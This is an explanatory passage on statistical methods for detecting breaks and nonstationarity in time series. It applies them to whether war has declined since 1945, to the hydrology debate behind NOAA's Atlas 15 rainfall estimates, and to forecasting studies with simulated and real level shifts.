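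Lexis also noticed that series based on fewer cases looked more stable. The variance of a yearly rate is the sum of the chance part, p(1 − p)/m, and the variance of the probability itself, which does not depend on m. In the claims series, changes in the probability contribute about 0.26 to the observed variance. If the insurer sold only 100 policies a year, the chance part would be 2.44 and the ratio would be about 1.1, so the change would be hard to detect.

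The ratio has two other weaknesses. It ignores the order of the years, so rates that rise steadily give the same result as those rates in random order. It can also be high when the process has not changed, because events within a year may be dependent. For example, a single hailstorm can produce hundreds of car insurance claims, so the yearly claim rate varies more than the formula for independent events predicts.

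### Breaks at known and unknown dates

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a break at a date chosen in advance. The forecaster fits the model separately to the data before and after that date, and then once to all the data. The separate fits always leave smaller residuals, so the question is whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. If S is the sum of squared residuals from the single fit, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the separate fits, k is the number of coefficients and n the number of observations, the statistic is

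F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)].

Suppose the model is a plain average, the noise has a variance of 1, and the averages of 50 old and 50 new observations differ by 0.5. Fitting a separate average to each half lowers the sum of squared errors from about 104 to 98, so F is 6.25. This exceeds 3.94, the cutoff for a test that raises a false alarm in 5 percent of unchanged records, so the forecaster would report a break.

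The cutoff assumes that the residuals are independent and have the same variance before and after the date. If each residual instead equals 0.9 times the previous one plus independent noise, the true standard error is about 4.4 times the assumed one, and the test finds a break in about 65 percent of long unchanged records. The test can also miss a change that later reversed. For example, if the mean is higher only in the middle half of a record, the first and second halves have the same expected average.

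Forecasters often choose the date after seeing where the series seems to jump, which amounts to picking the largest of many F statistics. In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how large that maximum tends to be when nothing has changed. For one coefficient, and a search over the middle 70 percent of a long record, the 5 percent cutoff is about 8.7 instead of 3.84, so the F of 6.25 would no longer count as a break. The search leaves out both ends because estimates from only a few observations are very noisy. A forecaster with 100 observations therefore cannot look for a break in the last 15, where a break would matter most.

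In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimize the total squared residuals, then tests whether one more break improves the fit by more than chance would. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) explains other methods, which add a penalty for each break. A common penalty is the logarithm of n for each added parameter. A break in the mean adds two parameters, a date and a new mean, so its penalty in the example is 2 × log 100, or 9.2. The break improves the fit by only 6.25 on the same scale, so this method would not include it.

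These methods assume that the process is constant between breaks. If the mean drifts steadily, they approximate the drift with a series of steps and report breaks that never happened. They also tend to find breaks in a random walk, because its long swings give different stretches different averages.

### Cumulative sums

A small shift is hard to see in any one observation but adds up over many. E. S. Page, a British statistician, used this fact in 1954 to monitor factory output. For each new observation, the inspector calculates how many standard deviations it lies above the old mean, subtracts an allowance of 0.5, and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it would turn negative. The inspector takes a total above 5 as a sign that the mean has risen.

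With independent normal observations and no change, a false alarm occurs about every 940 observations on average. A rise of one standard deviation adds an average of 0.5 per observation to the total and triggers the alarm after about 10 observations. A rise of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 140 observations to trigger the alarm, because it is smaller than the allowance and the total tends to fall back.

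Economists apply cumulative sums to the errors of a forecasting model. This catches a change that makes the forecasts too high or too low on average. But if the slope of a relation changes while the input averages zero, the errors get larger but still average zero, and the sum may not reveal the change.

### Tests with opposite null hypotheses

Tests for a random walk differ from tests for stationarity in their null hypothesis, the assumption kept unless the data contradict it. The unit-root test that David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published in 1979 has a random walk as its null. It regresses each change in the series on the previous level. In a stationary series, high values tend to be followed by falls, so the slope is negative. In a random walk, the true slope is zero, but the t-statistic for the estimated slope does not follow the usual distribution, so the 5 percent cutoff is about −2.9.

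In 1992 Denis Kwiatkowski and three colleagues published a test, known as KPSS, whose null hypothesis is that the series is stationary. It keeps a running total of the series' deviations from its average and measures how far that total strays from zero. The total strays much further in a random walk than in a stationary series. Many economists use both tests.

| | KPSS does not reject stationarity | KPSS rejects stationarity |
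|---|---|---|
| **Unit-root test rejects a random walk** | Evidence of a stationary series | Neither model fits, perhaps because of a break |
| **Unit-root test does not reject a random walk** | Too little data to tell | Evidence of a random walk |

The bottom left cell is common because unit-root tests often fail to reject a random walk when a series is stationary but persistent. If each value keeps 0.95 of the previous deviation from the mean, the Dickey–Fuller test rejects a random walk only about one time in eight with 100 observations. The rest of the time, someone who takes this failure to reject as proof of a random walk will difference a series that did not need it.

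The name "stationarity test" is also too broad. KPSS tests for a wandering level, so a series whose noise doubles halfway through will often pass, as will the earlier series that is ±1 on odd days and normal on even days.

### Data that arrive one at a time

The tests for breaks and random walks above are designed for a complete record. Repeating a 5 percent test as new data arrive raises the chance of at least one false alarm. That chance is about 19 percent after ten evenly spaced tests, and it approaches 100 percent if testing continues indefinitely.

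ADWIN (short for "adaptive windowing"), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, uses a stricter threshold to allow for this. It keeps a window of recent observations between 0 and 1, such as whether each forecast was wrong. After each new observation, it compares the averages of the older and newer parts of the window for every way of splitting it. If a split into n₀ old and n₁ new observations gives a difference larger than

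√[(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ)/2],

where n is the length of the window and δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm at each step, ADWIN drops the oldest observations and checks again. The window grows while the process is stable and shrinks after a change.

With 900 old observations, 100 new ones and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.25. If the event's probability is near one half, that is almost five standard errors of the difference. A jump from 0.2 to 0.8 triggers a cut after about 16 observations, but a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 could go unnoticed for hundreds. Bifet and Gavaldà also gave a more sensitive threshold that uses the observed variance. Both thresholds assume independent observations.

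Another approach, described in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), treats testing as gambling. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and bets against exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the data is equally likely. The tester gives each observation a score for how unusual it is, such as its distance from the average of the others. The p-value of the newest observation is the share of observations so far with a score at least as high, with ties broken at random. Under exchangeability, the newest observation is equally likely to hold any rank, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

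*WATCH* (2025) uses a bet that multiplies the capital by 1 + ε(p − 0.5) for each p-value p. With a negative ε, the capital grows when p-values are small, meaning that new observations look unusual. With ε = −1.5, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.6, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.4. The bet is fair because the average multiplier is 1 if nothing has changed.

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved that the chance that the capital in a fair game ever reaches C times its starting value is at most 1/C. *ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift* (2024) explains that a tester who starts with a capital of 1 and reaches 100 can therefore reject exchangeability at the 1 percent level. The tester can check the capital after every observation, indefinitely, without raising the chance of a false alarm above 1 percent. Ten p-values of 0.1 in a row are enough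 to reach 100.

A fair bet must break even on average under every exchangeable process. A bet that the next value will exceed 10 does not, because exchangeable processes differ in how often that happens. Ranks behave the same way in all of them, so the tester bets only on p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that someone who sees the full data sequence and bets fairly can never gain or lose anything. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) uses a different game, in which the tester takes the observations two at a time and bets on which came first, a fair coin toss if the data are exchangeable.

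Betting tests typically lose capital while the process stays the same. With ε = −1.5 the capital shrinks by about 11 percent per observation, so after 100 observations without a change it is typically around 0.00001. Reaching 100 then takes about 35 p-values of 0.1 in a row, instead of the ten needed at the start. Testers reduce this problem by spreading the capital over several values of ε and shifting it between them. They also have limited time to detect a change, because the new observations gradually join the comparison group and stop looking unusual.

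An alarm does not always mean that the process changed. A stationary series in which each value keeps, on average, 0.9 of the previous value's deviation from the mean isn't exchangeable either, so a tester with suitable bets can make money on it.

### Why passing a test is weak comfort

Pooling old and new data makes the estimate worse when the shift in the mean exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two averages. A test at the 5 percent significance level for a break at a known date detects a shift of one standard error only 17 percent of the time. The shift must reach 2.8 standard errors for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time.

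The table uses the earlier example of 900 old observations and 100 new ones. The last two columns give the expected squared error in estimating the new mean, divided by the error from using the new data alone.

| True shift, in standard errors | Chance that the test detects it | Error if the forecaster always pools | Error if the forecaster pools unless the test detects a break |
|---|---|---|---|
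| 0 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 17% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 32% | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 52% | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 98% | 14.5 | 1.2 |

Testing first protects the forecaster against large breaks and keeps much of the benefit of pooling when nothing has changed. But for shifts between about one and four standard errors, it does worse than discarding the old data. At one standard error, where pooling and discarding are equally good, it does worse than both, because the test discards the old data mainly in samples where the new average is far from the true mean.

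If the forecaster doesn't know the date of the possible change, the cutoff rises from 1.96 to about 2.95 standard errors, and the shift may have to be as large as 3.8 standard errors for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time. Waiting for more data helps, but slowly. In the example, one standard error is 0.105 standard deviations of the noise. A test would need about 3,300 new observations to detect a shift of that size 80 percent of the time, and by then the forecaster would no longer need the 900 old ones.

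### What no test can settle

Every test above compares the null hypothesis with particular alternatives. Daniil Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, points out that no test can compare a hypothesis with every alternative. Whatever data are observed, the alternatives would include a process that was certain to produce exactly those data, and those data cannot count against it.

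Even if a process is known to be stationary and ergodic before and after any change, no method can reliably decide whether a change happened, however long the record. But Ryabko shows how a forecaster who knows that there was one change can find roughly where it was, if the stretches before and after it are long. For every possible date, the forecaster compares the frequencies of all patterns before and after it, then picks the date with the largest difference.

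The reason is that the frequencies in a stationary ergodic process can settle arbitrarily slowly. In the earlier example, someone swaps the coin for another with a one-in-a-million chance before each toss. If 10,000 tosses happen to contain one swap, the record looks as if someone had replaced the coin for good, although the process is stationary. A much longer record would reveal the repeated swaps, but they could be rarer still in another process. Ryabko proves that, for any method of deciding whether two samples come from the same process, there is a process for which the method never stops changing its answer.

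Testing for a change becomes possible if the forecaster can assume a limit on how slowly the frequencies settle. If the observations within each stretch are independent, the standard error of an average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, and a difference of ten standard errors between stretches almost certainly means a change. Dependent data can also be tested if the forecaster is willing to assume, for example, that the correlation time is at most 20, so that 1,000 observations are worth at least 50 independent ones. Ryabko notes that such limits on dependence cannot be verified against the general alternative that the process is merely stationary. They have to come from knowledge of the subject.

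Some hypotheses can be tested against all other stationary ergodic processes. Ryabko gives two examples, the hypothesis that the data are i.i.d. and the hypothesis that the next value depends only on a fixed number of previous ones.

### Has war become rarer since 1945?

No war since 1945 has matched the scale of the Second World War, and some historians and political scientists call this period the "long peace". Aaron Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) tested whether the long peace could have arisen by chance, without a change in the process that produces wars. It used the Correlates of War list of 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

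The sizes of interstate wars are extremely heavy-tailed. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) estimates that the probability density of a war with x deaths is proportional to 1/x^1.53 when x is above about 7,000. This gives a tail exponent of 0.53, and a distribution with a tail exponent of 1 or less has no finite mean. We would therefore learn little from comparing average deaths before and after 1945, so Clauset counted "large" wars, the quarter with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

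| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| of which 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset kept the dates of the wars and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 actual sizes. Of these simulated histories, 62 percent contained a 64-year period with five or fewer large wars. He then extended the simulations into the future and found that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance.

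The 62 percent figure includes quiet periods anywhere in the record. Someone with a reason to suspect a change around 1940 could ask how likely a quiet period was at that point. If the 24 large wars were scattered at random over the 181 years, five or fewer would fall between 1940 and 2003 about 10 percent of the time. That is more suggestive but still not significant at the 5 percent level.

The test is also weak. With 24 wars, a 5 percent test looking only for a decline would detect a halving of the rate of large wars in 1940 about 39 percent of the time. Clauset acknowledges that the small sample is probably part of the reason for the long wait, and that he can rule out only a dramatic change. He told Nautilus that a model using information on who fought, where and why might shorten the wait.

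Other researchers found changes in the same data. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modeled the whole distribution of battle deaths instead of only the largest wars, and found that 1950 was the most likely date of a change. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that 1939 and 1965 are also likely candidates. Fagan and colleagues used a method suited to heavy tails that compares whole distributions instead of means, and found changes in the 19th century, around the world wars and near the end of the Cold War.

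In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel object to the Correlates of War data because, for the 19th century, the list includes only wars between states that Britain or France recognized. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the period before 1945 look too peaceful. They used a newer list, Project Mars, with 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Up to 1950 there were 1.34 wars a year, a rate that would have produced 82 wars from 1951 to 2011. There were 49, and they put the chance of so few at less than 1 in 10,000 if the rate had not changed.

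That probability is too low because the calculation treats the earlier rate as known exactly and 1950 as a date chosen in advance. Earlier studies of many of the same wars had already pointed to that date. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, the fall is 3.3 standard errors, still above the cutoff of 2.95 for a date found by searching. For wars above the median size, it is only 1.6. Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a decline among the largest quarter of wars, and calculated that their test would usually miss a 30 percent fall in the rate even in the larger group of wars above the median.

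Their evidence is stronger when they divide deaths by world population. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that this almost always produces an apparent decline, even if the number and size of wars never changed. Both measures are legitimate, since deaths divided by population approximate a person's risk of dying in battle and unadjusted deaths measure the size of wars.

All these calculations treat wars as arriving independently. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) finds that the intervals between conflicts from 1814 to 2014 are heavy-tailed. If so, long lulls are more common than these tests assume, and the evidence for a decline is weaker. *Forecasting* (2020), citing work by Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb, likewise holds that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. Clauset, and Spagat and colleagues, each tested the assumption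 of independent arrivals on their own data and could not reject it, though with so few wars such a test can miss substantial clustering.

Conventional wars overall have probably become less frequent since 1950, but there is little evidence on whether the largest ones have. Clauset's model, which assumes that the process producing wars does not change, gives a 43 percent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within a century. If the rate of such wars had halved, the chance would be about 25 percent. The record is too short to tell which figure is closer.

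## The dispute over stationarity in flood and rainfall estimates

Engineers who design dams, bridges and storm drains need to estimate the chances of floods and rainstorms rarer than almost any in their records. They have traditionally assumed that the probability distribution of these events does not change over time. Since 2008 hydrologists have argued openly about whether to keep that assumption, and the US government is now replacing it in its official rainfall estimates.

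### What a "100-year" storm is

In October 2026, up to 8 inches of rain fell on the mountains of southern Colorado in four days. In the San Luis Valley, which usually gets 7 to 9 inches a year, several stations had their wettest two days in a century or more of measurements. Meteorologists describe such storms by their return period. As Schumacher explains in *One of the most extreme rainstorms in state records* (2026), a "100-year" storm has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year.

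If years are independent, a place that has just had a 100-year storm still has a 1 percent chance of another next year, although the name may lead people to think it is safe for a century. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such storm is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 percent.

That calculation assumes the yearly chance stays the same. If it climbs steadily from 1 percent to 2 percent over the 30 years, the chance of at least one such storm is about 36 percent. The name "100-year storm" also stops making sense. With a constant chance of 1 percent, the average wait is 100 years, but if the chance keeps climbing at that pace, the average wait is less than 50 years.

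### From a few decades of maxima to a rare storm

After floods in West Virginia in June 2016, the National Weather Service called the rainfall in some places, more than 10 inches in 24 hours, a thousand-year event. *How can we call something a thousand-year storm*, a US government explainer, describes how statistics make such a label possible when many stations have less than a century of data. A 50-year record has a 60 percent chance of containing no 100-year storm, so hydrologists have to extrapolate from smaller storms.

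They usually take the largest daily rainfall of each year and fit the generalized extreme value distribution to these maxima. A theorem about the largest of many observations, comparable to the one that makes averages approximately normal, justifies the choice. The distribution has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ, which sets how heavy the upper tail is. The depth that a year's maximum exceeds with probability p is

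μ + (σ/ξ) × [(−ln(1 − p))^(−ξ) − 1].

Suppose that μ is 50 millimeters and σ is 15. The table gives the resulting depths in millimeters for three values of the shape.

| Shape ξ | 10-year storm | 100-year storm | 1,000-year storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 119 | 154 |
| 0.1 | 88 | 138 | 199 |
| 0.2 | 93 | 163 | 274 |

The shape parameter ξ hardly affects the estimate of the 10-year storm, which a 50-year record should contain about five times, but it greatly affects the estimates for rarer storms. Fifty years of maxima give ξ with a standard error of about 0.1, so all three rows could fit the same record.

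To reduce this uncertainty, hydrologists pool records from nearby stations with similar weather. This adds information, but less than the same number of independent stations would, because one storm often hits several nearby stations. Pooling also adds bias if the stations differ.

A single wrong entry can matter a great deal. During Hurricane Floyd in September 1999, an observer at Murfreesboro, North Carolina, recorded 11.10 inches of rain in a day, but the archive stored it as 1.10. Staff at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) found the error while searching old documents for missing extremes, according to the *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026).

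The calculation assumes stationarity twice. The fit treats every year's maximum as a draw from the same distribution, so a storm in 1930 counts as much as one in 2020. The designer then assumes the fitted curve will hold for the coming decades. Small changes in rainfall matter because the tail of the distribution is steep. In the middle row of the table, a 13 percent increase in the depth of storms at every return period raises the annual chance of exceeding 138 millimeters from 1 to 2 percent.

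### "Stationarity is dead"

In 2008 the hydrologist P. C. D. Milly and six colleagues argued in the *Science* article *Stationarity Is Dead* that water planners should no longer assume stationarity by default. They defined stationarity as the idea that natural systems vary within an "unchanging envelope of variability". Planners had long assumed they could correct for the effects of dams, drainage and land clearing on river basins. But Milly and his colleagues argued that a warming climate changes rainfall and river flows themselves, and that further warming is unavoidable even if emissions fall sharply. They called for models whose probabilities change over time, informed by climate projections.

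The physical argument that warming intensifies heavy rain is strong, because air can hold about 7 percent more water vapor for each degree Celsius it warms. *NOAA Atlas 15 Pilot Technical Report* (Perica, Hanrahan and colleagues, 2025) cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's finding that heavy rain in North America is extremely likely to become more intense and frequent at 2°C of warming. River floods are harder to predict because they also depend on snow, how wet the soil already is and what people have built upstream.

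### Change without a changing process

The hydrologists Alberto Montanari and Demetris Koutsoyiannis replied in 2014 with a paper subtitled *Stationarity is immortal!* They held that stationarity is a property of models. Each river has only one record, and nobody can repeat the twentieth century to check whether its floods had a fixed distribution. A hydrologist can only ask whether a stationary model describes the record well enough.

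On this view, a nonstationary model is justified only if a hydrologist knows a mechanism that determines how the distribution changes over time, including in years not yet observed. Otherwise the change is unpredictable and belongs in the random part of a stationary model. The insurer's claim rate, which switched between 2 and 6 percent, was a stationary process of this kind, although ten years of claims could easily look like a trend.

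Koutsoyiannis had argued for years that natural records swing slowly in just this way. The evidence goes back to Harold Edwin Hurst, a British hydrologist who worked in Egypt and wanted to know how large a reservoir the Nile needed. In 1951 he reported that high and low years cluster over very long periods, in the Nile's records and in many other natural series. Hydrologists call this long-term persistence and measure it with the Hurst coefficient H. In the standard model, the average of n years has variance

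σ² × n^(2H − 2).

With H = 0.5, the variance of the mean is the familiar σ²/n. When H is larger, the correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite, and the usual formula for the correlation time fails. With H = 0.8, the correlation between neighboring years is 0.52, and between years a century apart it is still about 0.08. The effective sample size is n^(2 − 2H), which for 100 years with H = 0.8 is 100^0.4, or about 6.

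| Hurst coefficient | Independent years that 100 years are worth | Independent years that 1,000 years are worth | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 40 | 251 | 6 times |
| 0.7 | 16 | 63 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 6 | 16 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 4 | about 1,000 times |

When the Hurst coefficient H is 0.8, a century of record gives the mean with a standard error of 0.40σ, against 0.10σ if the years were independent. Slow swings in such a record can also be mistaken for a change in the process. Someone who compares the first 50 years with the last 50, using a test that assumes independence, will find a significant difference about 40 percent of the time even when the process has not changed. Timothy Cohn and Harry Lins showed by simulation in 2005 that trend tests which ignore persistence greatly overstate the significance of trends.

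Under this argument, the past is still an uncertain guide. With H = 0.8, the average of the next 30 years typically differs from that of the past 100 by 0.47σ, more than twice the 0.21σ expected under independence. A designer who accepts persistence should therefore allow a wider margin than the traditional calculation gives. Milly's position differs because warming gives a reason to expect heavier rain, whereas persistence can make the next 30 years either wetter or drier than the past.

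Persistence is also hard to establish from the disputed record. A century of data gives only a rough estimate of H, and a steady trend raises that estimate, so apparently strong persistence may come from a changing process. Weak trend tests are a problem for both sides, since failing to find a trend is poor evidence that there is none.

### What a trend term costs

Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby raised a more practical objection in *Stationarity is undead* (2015). Each parameter that lets the distribution change has to be estimated from the same short record, and the added uncertainty can outweigh the bias it removes. They reanalyzed floods on Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey, which earlier studies had used to illustrate nonstationary methods. They concluded that a trend chosen only because it fits the record does not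 necessarily make estimates of extreme floods more credible. Such a model also assumes that the trend will continue for the whole life of the structure. Without evidence of a definite mechanism, they preferred a stationary model with realistic uncertainty intervals.

We can check the objection by estimating the mean yearly maximum. Suppose a station has 60 years of independent maxima with a mean of 60 millimeters and a standard deviation of 22, as in the middle row of the table of storm depths. To estimate the mean d years from the middle of the record, a hydrologist can use the plain average or fit a straight line. If the true slope is b, bias adds b²d² to the expected squared error of the average. The line has no bias, but uncertainty in its slope adds d² times the squared standard error of the fitted slope. For any d other than zero, the line is therefore better only if the true slope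 is larger in magnitude than that standard error.

Here that standard error is 0.17 millimeters a year, or 10 millimeters over the 60 years. One degree of warming over that time, at 7 percent a degree, would raise the mean maximum by about 4 millimeters. Fitting a trend at this one station would therefore make the estimate worse on average, even though the trend is real. With data pooled from the equivalent of six independent stations with the same trend, fitting it would improve the estimate on average.

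Milly and his colleagues, with two further authors, replied to their critics in 2015 to clear up misunderstandings and mark points of agreement and dispute. They maintained that human influence on the climate is too large for planners to assume stationarity by default. This is compatible with much of what the critics said, because greenhouse warming is the kind of mechanism that Montanari and Koutsoyiannis, and Serinaldi and Kilsby, demanded. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone knows the effect of warming on a particular river well enough to improve an estimate. The calculation above suggests that this depends on how many stations one can pool and whether the trend comes from physics or from the record alone.

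### From Atlas 14 to Atlas 15

American engineers get their rainfall figures from NOAA's Atlas 14, whose first twelve volumes appeared between 2004 and 2024. Many design standards and floodplain rules refer to it. It pools yearly maxima from neighboring stations, fits the extreme value distribution to them and assumes a stationary climate. In 2022 NOAA received money under the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law to replace it with Atlas 15.

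The new method keeps the same distribution but lets two of its parameters depend on global temperature. Let M be the average yearly maximum at a place, and G the 30-year average of global temperature above its level in 1851–1900. Then

location = a₁ × M × (1 + a₂ × G) and scale = b₁ × M × (1 + b₂ × G).

The atlas keeps the shape fixed over time because outliers affect it so strongly that letting it change could produce absurd values. It assumes that rainfall follows global temperature, instead of extrapolating a trend over calendar years, and estimates the strength of that link from the data. This is the sort of mechanism the critics had asked for.

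Suppose that a₂ and b₂ are both 0.07. G was about 1.1°C in 2023, so location and scale would both be 7.7 percent above their preindustrial values. For a place with the preindustrial values in the middle row of the first table, the old 100-year storm would now have a 1.5 percent chance each year.

NOAA released a pilot for Montana in September 2024. It chose the state for its varied terrain and because Atlas 14 had just covered it, which allowed a direct comparison. For each station, the method assigns a weight to every other station within 160 kilometers. A station gets full weight if it is within 70 kilometers and similar in elevation and rainfall, and less as the distance or differences grow. If a high enough mountain ridge lies between the two stations, the weight is zero.

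To test whether the trend terms improved the model, Perica and colleagues set a₂ and b₂ to zero and compared the two fits, with a penalty for each extra parameter. The model with trends did better where rainfall had changed most, and the stationary model did better where it had changed little. We would expect this from Serinaldi and Kilsby's argument, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in Smith (2025), *NOAA Atlas 15 Overview*, a set of NOAA slides which says that the new models are more reliable than the old, especially where rainfall is changing. Perica and colleagues expect larger trends, mostly upward, in the Midwest and East.

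The pilot's 100-year estimates are generally within about 20 percent of those in Atlas 14, some higher and some lower. A 20 percent difference in depth can still mean a large difference in risk. If the true depths in the earlier example were 20 percent greater than the atlas said, the supposed 100-year storm would have a 2.7 percent chance each year. Perica and colleagues attribute the differences between the atlases largely to the trend terms, because the differences follow the map of estimated change since preindustrial times. The two atlases also use different fitting methods and weight neighboring stations differently, which may explain some of the gap.

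The pilot gives 90 percent confidence intervals from 1,000 simulations, which allow for errors in the parameters and for storms that hit several stations at once. The simulations draw yearly maxima from the fitted distributions, so the intervals are too narrow if rainfall has the slow swings that Koutsoyiannis describes.

### One volume or two

NOAA planned Atlas 15 in two volumes. Volume 1 gives the current chances of heavy rain, allowing for trends in past observations. Volume 2 multiplies these estimates by factors from climate models to give the chances in a warmer future. For the daily figures, the pilot used 16 global models and converted each model's output to local detail in two ways. The pilot smoothed the factors over a few hundred kilometers because the models provide little reliable information about smaller areas.

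Volume 2 also contains a stationarity assumption, that the chance of heavy rain at a given global temperature does not depend on when the world reaches that temperature. This lets a planner choose a level of warming without choosing a date, which is useful because the models reach 3°C of warming anywhere between 2040 and 2078 under the highest emissions scenario.

The geologist Dan Walker told the American Society of Civil Engineers' magazine that much US infrastructure lasts 50 to 100 years (ASCE, 2025), so an estimate of today's risk alone may be out of date for most of a structure's life. He added that designing for change need not always cost more, since in some places the detailed statistics may show little change or even a decrease.

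Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review of Volume 2 in spring 2025, according to the Daily Herald. According to Smith's June slides, the full release would "at this time" contain one volume, based on historical data. ASCE reports that work on Volume 2 was halted on July 10, days after floods in Texas had killed at least 135 people, and that the government reversed the halt about a week later. But the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *After Brief Delay, NOAA’s Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead* puts the pause at about a month.

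After the reversal, a NOAA statement quoted by the television station KVIA still referred to a single "national volume". On July 21 a spokeswoman told reporters that work on Volume 2 was "forthcoming", and the next day North Carolina State University, whose researchers were building much of the atlas, received official notice to restart (WGCU, 2025). In August the floodplain managers reported that NOAA had confirmed both volumes were going ahead.

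Later documents describe two volumes. *NOAA Atlas 15* (Hanrahan, 2025), an October presentation, describes present-day estimates in Volume 1 and future ones in Volume 2. In a questionnaire for reviewers of the preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states, NOAA asked which volume they would use, how to improve the "proposal to implement" Volume 2, and whether estimates by emissions scenario would be useful in addition to those by level of warming. The contents of Volume 2 were therefore less settled than those of Volume 1.

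The schedule has slipped as well. In the floodplain managers' timetable of August 2025, preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states were due that year. NOAA's project page later listed them for the beginning of 2026, and by May 2026 NOAA expected to release them by September. When Schumacher wrote about the Colorado storm at the end of October, the article linked to frequency estimates that were still on the Atlas 14 server.

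## What longer histories did for real forecasts

Researchers can check forecasts of sales, share returns or flu within days or months, whereas engineers may wait decades to learn whether their estimate of the 100-year storm was right. Researchers can therefore compare the errors of forecasts that used more or less of the past. With real data, though, they rarely know exactly when the process changed, which makes it hard to say why one forecast was more accurate than another. In a simulation, they know because they choose when the change happens.

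### Breaks of different ages

In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) simulated sets of 300 seasonal monthly series, each 144 months long. They used the same random numbers to make a second version of every series, identical to the first until a chosen month, when its level shifts by three times the median standard deviation of the series.

Three methods then forecast the last 18 months of both copies. The seasonal naive method repeats the latest value for the same calendar month. AutoETS chooses a form of exponential smoothing and fits it to the whole history. NHITS is a neural network that forecasts from the latest 18 months only. The first row of the table gives each method's average absolute error without a break, divided by the seasonal naive method's typical error in the earlier part of the record. The other rows show how much the break added.

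| When the level shifted | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 72 months before the forecast | +0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 36 months before | +0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 18 months before | +0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |
| 6 months before | +1.14 | +0.15 | +1.39 |
| 1 month before | +1.62 | +1.44 | +1.90 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | +1.14 | +1.28 | +1.33 |

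We can predict the seasonal naive column from how the method works. If the break is six months old, six of the last 12 values are still at the old level, and the method copies them into 12 of its 18 forecasts. If the break is one month old, 17 of the 18 forecasts are at the old level. The ratio of 12 to 17 is 0.71, close to the ratio of the two added errors, 0.70.

AutoETS did far better than the other two methods after a six-month-old break, although it was the only one that used the whole history. Exponential smoothing estimates the current level mostly from recent values and uses the rest of the record to set the weights. An old break still makes its forecasts slightly worse, probably because one large jump in the record raises the estimated weight on the newest observation. None of the methods could adjust for a shift that came after the forecast.

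Sprangers and colleagues also ran AutoETS on real series from M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 series, using either a short recent stretch or the full history. The unit used to measure error changes with the length of the record, so the table divides AutoETS's error by that of the seasonal naive method, whose forecasts don't depend on that length.

| Series | Short history | Relative error, short history | Relative error, full history |
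|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 96 hours | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| Daily | 28 days | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Weekly | 104 weeks | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Monthly | 36 months | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Quarterly | 16 quarters | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The full history reduced the error by a quarter for weekly series and by 6 to 11 percent for hourly, monthly and quarterly ones. Only the daily series showed no real difference. Many of these series must have changed over the years, but a method that discounts old values can use a long record and still estimate the current level mainly from recent values.

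### Share returns

Share returns should be a hard case for long histories, since investors trade away the patterns they learn about. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Agostino Capponi and four colleagues asked how the best length of history depends on the complexity of the model. They proved that if a forecaster fits a model to the last k periods, its squared error exceeds that of the best possible forecast, with high probability and up to constant factors, by at most

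misfit + estimation noise + change.

The misfit is the error of the best model of the chosen type, and more data cannot reduce it. The estimation noise shrinks as the window grows, and for a linear model with d inputs and n observations it is of order d/n. The change is the largest distance between the present distribution and any distribution in the window. Capponi and colleagues measure that distance as the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. A more complex model reduces the misfit but adds estimation noise, so it needs a longer window, which may bring in more change.

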